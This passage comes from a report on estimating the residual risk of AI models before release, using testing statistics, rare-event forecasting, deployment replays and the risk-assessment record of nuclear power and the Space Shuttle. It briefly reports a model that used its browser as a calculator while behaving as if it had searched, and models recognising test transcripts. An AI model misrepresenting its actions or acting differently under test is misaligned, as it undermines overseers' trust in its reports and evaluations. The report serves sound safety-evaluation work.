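The cases from 2026 look more like jumps. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits (a measure of the number's length) since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu announced that he had factored one of 862 bits (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*), and Weis reached 896 bits sixteen days later. A forecaster extending the previous six years' trend would have expected almost no change that month. Codebreaking advanced just as suddenly. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

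But neither burst is a reliable measure of how much a single model improves after release. The Straits Times links the new solutions to the public release of stronger general-purpose models, and a stronger model needs a new estimate anyway. Some of the speed may also come from more people trying. Once one hobbyist has solved a cipher with AI, others will try it too, and a backlog of neglected puzzles can shrink quickly even if the models haven't improved.

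On this evidence, a margin works best for computing power, because testers can buy more of it before release and measure how performance changes. It may work for fine-tuning if testers can do the same training that an attacker would. For future tools, the size of the margin is a judgement informed by how much past tools added. Past gains on known tasks are almost no help with uses nobody has tried, because the difficulty is working out which other tasks should have been tested.

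### Defences after release

Assessors who count only the attackers' gains will overstate the risk, because defenders get better tools too. In the worked example, a filter that stops 90% of attempts instead of 80% would cancel out a new tool that doubles the chance of success at the third step. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers may need smaller safety buffers if they watch how people use a hosted model and restrict features or the frequency of access when they see a dangerous enhancement. A limit on repeated attempts would counter the gain from trying the third step three times.

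Attackers and defenders don't necessarily improve at the same rate, though, because an attacker needs only one good tool, while a defence helps only the organisations that install it. The developer also has less control over people who combine the model with software and hardware the developer never sees.

Defences added later can reduce the risk to encrypted files, but only partly. Factoring an 896-bit number doesn't break 2,048-bit keys, which Ivezic describes as still out of reach for ordinary computers, so owners of short keys can move to longer ones. They can also adopt newer methods such as ML-KEM, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. But in Eisele's demonstration of the switch to ML-KEM, the original RSA key still opens a file encrypted before the switch. If somebody copied a file while a weak key protected it, the owner can't strengthen that copy afterwards.

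## Whether tests can measure the chance of what they have not found

A developer can count how often its tests turn up something new, even though it can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of. Statisticians have methods for turning such counts into probabilities. If these methods work for AI systems, developers can estimate part of the allowance for unknown dangers instead of guessing it.

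### Clean tests and the rule of three

The simplest case is a run of tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, it is hard to believe in a failure rate that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. This is the rule of three.

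| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |

Regulators require drug companies to use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The paper adds that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule gives only an upper limit, and a system that passes 300 tests may have no fault at all.

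The rule is useful here because "failure" can mean any harmful result that the testers would recognise, so a run with no failures also limits the chance of harms that nobody listed beforehand. But the limit holds only if the testers notice the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects before relying on a trial that found none. If the people or programs that grade an AI system's answers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

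Thirty million tests may be affordable for short answers, since they would cost $300,000 at one cent each. They are unaffordable for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so 30 million such runs would cost about $5 billion.

### Why testing alone can't show extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a system have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

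Butler and Finelli examined two ways to shorten the wait. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs they examined, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

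The other approach is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A developer that uses one AI model to check another has a similar problem, because models with similar training may miss the same things.

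Systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Popular AI models receive far more inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

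### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person should believe after a long run without failures. If she starts with no opinion about the failure rate (which they represent with a particular formula), and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

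t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of another million.

Prior evidence can raise these figures, but most of the confidence must then come from that evidence rather than from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered a requirement for an even chance of running a million hours without failure, with only 1,000 hours of testing available. In one of their examples, an observer who gives the system a 50% chance after a failure-free test must have given it a 46% chance beforehand.

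That belief might come from the developer's record. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short. This estimate holds only if the next product is like the previous ten, and Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. An AI developer has the same difficulty when it argues that a new model is safe because earlier, weaker models were released safely.

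Tests of bridges and other physical structures are easier to generalize from than tests of software. An engineer can test a beam under twice its normal load and infer that it will bear a normal load, because strength varies smoothly. Software can handle one input correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same.

Regulators have responded partly by limiting how reliable they assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater reliability had to have a separate safety mechanism. This suggests that a developer should avoid uses that require an AI model to be more reliable than anyone can show. That is practical for a reactor but much harder for a model that the public can use for almost anything.

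### The chance of a new kind

Most AI models do fail in tests, so the rule of three soon stops applying to failures in general. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the failures that testers have seen to estimate the chance of meeting a kind they haven't. The estimate is

U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test shows a new kind is about 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

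This chance can be estimated from the tests already run. If any one of the 1,000 tests had come last, it would have been a surprise only if it showed a kind that none of the other 999 had shown, which is true of exactly 12 tests. If the next test is like the others, its chance of being a surprise is therefore roughly 12 in 1,000.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to software testing. Böhme borrowed from ecologists, who catch insects in a rainforest and estimate how many species they have missed. His tests come from a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of random inputs, and an input's "species" might be the path it takes through the code. He calls U the discovery probability.

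Most new species in this sense are harmless. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) explains how the chance of finding one still limits the risk of a bug. If no test has exposed an error, an input that exposes one would count as a new species, so the chance that the next test exposes an error can't exceed the chance that it finds a new species. If the discovery probability is 0.01%, the chance of an error is at most about 0.01%, though nobody knows what the error would be.

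The same counts can help a developer decide whether to continue testing. In the example with 12 kinds seen once, suppose 6 others appeared exactly twice. A standard formula then estimates the number of unseen kinds as 12² / (2 × 6) = 12. Another 1,000 tests should reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance of a surprise from 1.2% to about 0.4%. However, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) note in *Blind-Spot Mass*, which applies Good–Turing methods to gaps in the data behind machine-learning systems, that the formula gives a lower bound. Thousands more kinds could exist, each too rare to have appeared in the tests. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

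The 1.2% is also only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds whatever the true frequencies are. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / n)

For 1,000 tests, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the guaranteed ceiling is about 17%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take more than 250,000 tests. The estimate is usually much better than this worst case, but a developer that wants a tighter guarantee has to run the extra tests.

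### Tests that depend on earlier results

Good–Turing estimation assumes that each test is drawn independently from the same source, but testers rarely work that way. When a model does something strange, a sensible tester tries variations to find the cause, and those variations produce the same kind of failure again.

If the tester in the example tries ten variations on each of 9 of the 12 kinds of failure seen only once, and reproduces all 9, only 3 kinds will have appeared just once. The estimate then falls to 3/1,090, or less than 0.3%, though the tester has learned nothing about the kinds still unseen. The remedy is to keep a random sample of tests separate from the follow-up work and calculate the estimate from that sample alone.

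Many fuzzers have this bias by design, because they generate new inputs by modifying earlier ones that produced interesting behavior. Böhme tested his estimators on six programs by running a fuzzer of this type for the equivalent of eight months. He found the bias was fairly low and shrank as the number of tests grew. He called the study preliminary, and it concerned ordinary programs, so it is weak evidence about the bias when people try to make an AI model misbehave.

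The decision about when to stop testing can also make the estimate misleading. A developer that checks the estimate every day and releases the model as soon as it looks low enough will sometimes release it when the estimate is low only by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a limit that remains valid however often the developer checks.

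Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some threshold, say 1%. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by 1% after each test without a new kind and falls by 99% after each test with one. If the true chance is 1% or higher, the gambler makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler reaches that point, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind has fallen below 1%. This takes about 300 tests without a new kind of failure, which matches the rule of three. In the full method, the gambler spreads the money over many bet sizes and starting dates, because early tests find so many new failures that they would ruin anyone who bet from the beginning.

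Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, using an AI model to sort the failures into 538 kinds. Their limit was tighter than the ones based on Good–Turing estimation. Even so, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When a cheap and imperfect AI grader did most of the checking, the method needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions.

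A threshold of 10% is far too high for dangerous failures, and reaching a lower one would take more sessions. The result also depends on how finely people divide the failures. If they used five broad kinds instead of 538, nearly all would appear within a few sessions, and the chance of seeing a "new" kind would drop close to zero even though the agent had not changed.

### Forecasting from the worst few queries

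When testers can name a behaviour in advance, they can learn more from each test by measuring how likely a query is to produce it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did this rather than only recording whether the behaviour occurred. A query that a model nearly always refuses might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and recording only a pass would lose that information.

Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest of these chances grows with the number of queries. Extreme-value theory, which engineers also use to predict floods higher than any on record, implies that such maximums often follow a regular pattern. In an invented example of the pattern they assume, the most dangerous query in 100 has a chance of 1 in 10⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving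 1 in 100 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 among 100,000. The developer could forecast these higher chances from the test of 1,000 queries, even though none of those queries came close to succeeding.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of settings, the forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

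The average forecasting error in those settings was about a factor of 50, though most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts rest on only the ten highest scores in the sample, so one unusual query can shift them a lot. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out the many other ways to give the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

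They also forecast the chance that at least one of many answers would be harmful, which can be high even when every query looks safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

None of the forecasts reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the sample, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue, and it may, but they lacked the resources to check.

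Later work has mostly tried to measure small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides a rare event into stages. If 1 answer in 100 gets a third of the way to the harmful result, 1 in 100 of those gets two thirds of the way, and 1 in 100 of those reaches it, the overall chance is one in a million. A tester who restarts from the answers that reached each stage can estimate this with a few thousand samples instead of several million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, but judges from the model's internal activity which unfinished answers are likely to become harmful.

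These methods make small probabilities easier to measure, but only for events someone has defined. Their estimates also depend on the mix of queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with the prompts.

### Replaying real conversations

The obvious way to get the right mix of queries is to take them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then counted them again in real use after the release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

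The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half between models, replayed conversations predicted the direction 92% of the time for the kinds of banned content that OpenAI's usual difficult prompts also covered. Those prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were useful mainly where a rate had changed, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

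Williams and colleagues badly underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the software used for the replays and the software that served real users. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the replays had perfectly matched real conditions.

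The replays also addressed the more awkward problem that a model may recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to say which transcripts were tests, it correctly flagged at least 98.9% of ordinary tests and wrongly flagged 5.4% of real conversations. The replays looked much more like real use than the ordinary tests did.

The rule of three still applies to rare dangers, though. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

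### When use stops resembling the tests

All these methods assume that future use will resemble the tests. Littlewood and Strigini stated this condition for ordinary software and added that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

A small change in use can matter a great deal. Imagine that 1% of the test sessions involve a new tool, that a session with the tool has a 20% chance of showing a new kind of failure, and that any other session has a 1% chance. The overall chance is

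(0.99 × 1%) + (0.01 × 20%) = 1.2%

If the tool becomes popular after release and appears in 30% of sessions, the chance becomes

(0.7 × 1%) + (0.3 × 20%) = 6.7%

The model hasn't changed, and the original 1.2% was correct for the sessions it described.

Li and colleagues can correct for a change like this if the developer knows about it in advance. They weight each test by how common its type of task will be in use, divided by how common it was in the tests. Here each session with the tool would count 30 times. But 1,000 tests would include only about ten such sessions, so the corrected figure would be very uncertain. If the tool didn't exist during testing, as is often the case with tools and uses that appear after release, there would be no sessions to reweight.

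Williams and colleagues found that gradual changes in what users asked caused less error than the faulty copy of the software did. This is encouraging for a chatbot whose users' behavior changes little from month to month. Their main study left out business customers, file attachments, coding agents and developers who build the model into their own products, where the tools probably change faster. They say the study isn't evidence about a sudden change in what a model can access.

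Attackers deliberately break the condition. A failure that an ordinary user would trigger once in 10 million conversations may depend on an odd combination of words. An attacker who discovers the combination can use it every time and publish it for others. The rate of one in 10 million was accurate for accidental failures, but it is almost no help in predicting how often the failure will occur once attackers know the combination. Jones and colleagues studied people who ask for dangerous information without adapting to the model's replies, and left those who do adapt to later research.

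A developer can at least keep measuring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest using their forecasts, with real queries in place of the test set, to judge how much longer a deployment can safely continue. This handles gradual change better than any test before release, and it suits estimates that expire on a set date. It is much less useful against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

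### How bad the new kinds are

A discovery probability counts every new kind of failure equally, regardless of severity. In the example with 1,000 tests, the estimate would be 1.2% whether the next new kind was a badly formatted table or a deleted hospital database.

For a risk estimate, the difference is enormous. If every new kind of failure costs $10, a 1.2% chance adds 12 cents to the expected loss from each use. If one new failure in 10,000 costs $1 billion, it adds

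0.012 × 0.0001 × $1 billion = $1,200

for each use. No count of kinds can show which of these is closer to the truth. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that it applies to any method based on sampling, because an event too rare for any feasible test to detect could still do unlimited harm.

Counting can therefore replace some of the guesswork in the allowance for unknown pathways that Collman and colleagues want. It can help estimate how often surprises will occur in ordinary use, but not how much harm they will cause.

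The testers could count only severe failures, such as those that would cost more than $1 million. If they have seen some, the estimate is informative, but a developer that has seen several probably shouldn't release the model. If they have seen none, f₁ is zero, so the Good–Turing estimate is also zero, which nobody should believe. The tests alone then support no better limit than the rule of three. After a million tests without a severe failure, that limit would be 3 severe failures in a million uses, or 3,000 in a billion. To justify a lower limit, the developer needs other evidence, such as evidence that the model can't do what the harm requires or that a safeguard would stop it.

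## How risk estimates have fared in nuclear power and spaceflight

No practical amount of testing can rule out a rare catastrophe, so any estimate of residual risk will leave something out. Nuclear engineers and NASA have relied on such incomplete estimates for about fifty years, and their experience can help show whether the estimates are still useful. Both knew far more about what could go wrong with a reactor or a rocket than anyone knows about a new AI model.

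### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and if the cooling fails, the core can melt and release radioactive material. In 1957 US officials estimated an upper limit on the damage from a large accident, but nobody then thought it possible to estimate how likely one was. A team led by Norman Rasmussen later tried to do so in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in 1975. No commercial reactor had yet had a core melt, so the team calculated the probability from the failure rates of valves, pumps and pipes, often using records from other industries. Their estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), with an uncertainty of a factor of 5, giving a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

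After a long controversy, the regulator appointed seven reviewers. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound but the error bounds "greatly understated". A factor of 5 was too small, but the reviewers didn't have time to work out a better one. They also couldn't tell whether the central figure was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had overstated the risk by giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, but had understated it by dealing poorly with single events that disable several parts at once, and possibly by missing some accidents altogether.

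Some of the mistakes were basic. The team derived a probability curve for valves failing in a fire from a single observed failure time. They also applied detailed studies of two reactors to 98 others without widening the error range. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump control that, in one of the two reactors studied, cut the probability of a core melt after a certain kind of fault by a factor of ten.

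On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, was asked whether the findings might be right even though there was no way to measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," he replied. The nuclear industry was more confident. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* estimated that the study had overstated the average risk by a factor of about 12, and that any understatement would be by a factor of less than 4. But it also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

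Lewis and colleagues thought that no list of accidents could ever be complete, and that an analyst should instead show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. They disagreed among themselves about whether Rasmussen's team had met this test. Nobody had found a significant new accident sequence since 1975, but some of Lewis's group had "a nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up.

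### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Six months after the review, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water leaked out. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-backed comparison of predicted and actual failures by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, identifies poor diagnostic equipment in the control room as the main cause. Rasmussen's team had left this out of their estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling.

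But the Reactor Safety Study had also concluded that small leaks, disturbances during normal operation and human error contributed a large share of the total risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the regulator's research programme didn't reflect this. So the study had identified roughly the right kind of accident, and a regulator that ignored its absolute figures but followed its priorities would have been better prepared.

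The study looks worse in light of Fukushima. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. Rasmussen's team had treated earthquakes and fires as negligible contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had said they were unconvinced. The study covered American plants, so it contained no prediction about Fukushima itself, but an analyst who had used it to set priorities would have put earthquakes near the bottom.

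### Counting the accidents

Comparing the prediction with experience ought to be simple, but the answer depends on what counts as an accident and when the counting stops.

| What to count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants where a core melted (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors with severe accidents | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
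| The first two plants only | 2 | about 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Plants where the cause was already in the risk models | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 |

The count of five reactors comes from the physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. WISE campaigns against nuclear power, but the count is straightforward. The other three rows come from Benjamin and colleagues, who conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the study's figure.

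The tenfold end of that range is probably too high. It comes from the third row, which stops the count soon after the second accident, and a rate measured just after an accident tends to be higher than the long-run average. The fourfold figure is a better estimate, but it is based on only three accidents. If the true rate had been one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more in 15,080 reactor-years. Counting five reactors instead of three accidents would lower that chance to about 0.1%, but it would treat the three reactors at Fukushima as independent, even though the same tsunami hit them all.

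The rate of 1 in 5,000 is also just inside the range that Rasmussen's team gave. The team tended to report medians, which are lower than averages when a distribution has a long upper tail. If 1 in 20,000 is a median and the factor of 5 covers the middle 90% of the distribution, the average is about 1 in 12,000, and the observed rate was about two and a half times that. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the team never modelled, so including it tests whether their figure applied to reactors in general.

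Benjamin and colleagues rely most on the last row. They classify Fukushima as a known risk, while Chernobyl resulted from operators' actions that risk analyses at the time did not cover. By this classification, known risks caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the prediction. If they are right, Rasmussen's team estimated the risks they included fairly well, and the excess accidents came from risks they left out. But this conclusion depends on how they classify one accident, Fukushima, and they acknowledge that some people would call it an underrated risk.

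### How regulators handle what the model omits

*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), the current version of the US nuclear guidance, separates doubt about the numbers in a risk model, such as how often a pump fails, from doubt about the model's assumptions and from completeness uncertainty. A draft by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes in completeness uncertainty both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way of assessing.

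An analyst who knows about an omission can extend the model, or use pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing item hardly matters. Neither method works for dangers nobody has recognised. For those, regulators rely on protection that doesn't depend on listing every accident in advance, mainly safety margins, monitoring and several independent barriers. Nobody had fully foreseen how the core at Three Mile Island would melt, but the containment building, which had no counterpart at Chernobyl, kept in most of the radioactive material.

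The calculated risk is therefore one input to a decision, alongside engineering rules that apply regardless of the result. Regulators also consider it for unfamiliar designs. In August the commission issued trial guidance, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), for reactor types with much less operating history than light water reactors.

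### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

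NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers' rough judgement was much more accurate, although both groups had access to the same machine and the same records.

Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, which suggested a high risk. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for a mature design, and that special care might get it below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the probability of success for a crewed mission was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

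He also allowed for faults nobody had found. The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess amounted to one surprise in 500 engine flights. It was crude, but he based it on the rate of past surprises, and anyone could check the arithmetic.

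NASA had meanwhile treated signs of danger as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the design has failed, and the remaining two thirds are not a safety margin. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one.

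### What the first flights turned out to have risked

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and thirty years of experience to work out what the danger had been at various points in the programme. Benjamin and colleagues set her result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew, beside what analysts had estimated earlier:

| Date of estimate | Chance of losing the crew | Basis |
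|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | First in-house PRA, limited in scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar to 1995 |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full PRA, after the second loss |

The estimates apply to different dates, and the Shuttle became safer, so the later estimates aren't directly comparable with 1 in 12. But the formal models of the 1990s gave lower risks than the simpler 1983 estimate, and NASA lost Columbia in 2003.

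The retrospective figures also come from a model. collectSPACE's report on NASA's internal study gives slightly different ones, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. NASA completed its first 24 shuttle flights without a loss, which had only about a 7% chance of happening if those figures are right. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimates may be somewhat too high. The 24 clean flights should not have reassured anyone, because by the rule of three they were compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 8.

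Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have given at the time. They attribute most of the difference to underappreciated risks rather than unknown ones. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, as it later did when Columbia was destroyed. Even a complete list of dangers would have produced a wrong total, because the probabilities assigned to these two were too low.

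Human errors are harder to list, and a table of component failure rates would not include them. Williams, Ross and Nieberding attribute much of the optimism in the Shuttle estimates to the omission of human causes (*A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*). In 1999 a Titan rocket left its satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a zero instead of a one in the flight software. The checks missed the error partly because engineers had tested the software with default values instead of the flight values.

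One response is to multiply a new system's calculated risk by a factor based on how much risk past calculations missed. Across the world's launch systems up to 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which was developed hurriedly, and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta, which reused parts proven on an earlier rocket, the two were almost equal. Applied to the invented estimate of 0.02 successful attacks a year, these factors give between 0.02 and 0.2. If the limit were 0.05, the choice of factor would decide whether the developer could release the system, and there is no reason to think an AI model resembles Delta more than Soyuz.

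### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for this kind of error. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a million gives the probability only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

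Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. Then

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the answer.

A 1% chance that a risk estimate is flawed isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical research which estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. A risk estimate can be wrong because of an error in its background theory, its model of the particular system or its arithmetic. If these are 99%, 95% and 99% likely to be sound, the whole argument is only 93% likely to be sound.

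The formula matters most for very low estimates and would barely change an estimate of 10%. Westinghouse has put the chance of a core melt in its AP1000 reactor at roughly 1 in 2 million a year. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and the reactor is no safer than the historical rate of 1 in 5,000, the estimate rises to about 1 in 400,000, five times as high.

A flawed argument may overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but an estimate of one in a million can fall only slightly and can rise a great deal. Some doubt always remains because any argument might be flawed, though Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces it. If two such arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the first example drops from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is difficult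 to achieve, however. For example, two analysts who rely on the same test results for an AI model share any mistake in those tests.

Choosing a value for P(X|not A), the probability of X if the analysis is wrong, requires the same guess as adding an allowance for unlisted dangers. For reactors, assessors can at least base that guess on the accident record. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) started from the record of core melts and near misses, then adjusted it using the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, which they treated as an expert's opinion. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

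### Ranking repairs with a bad total

The Reactor Safety Study led directly to repairs, despite the errors in its total risk estimate. It found that the largest single contributor to core melt in one common type of reactor was a weakness involving a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. The affected reactors had been fixed by 1978. Lewis and colleagues called the study's method the best available guide to what matters for reactor safety, but advised the regulator not to use its absolute figures uncritically. Where data were poor, they wanted analysts to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, without feeling obliged to put a number on everything.

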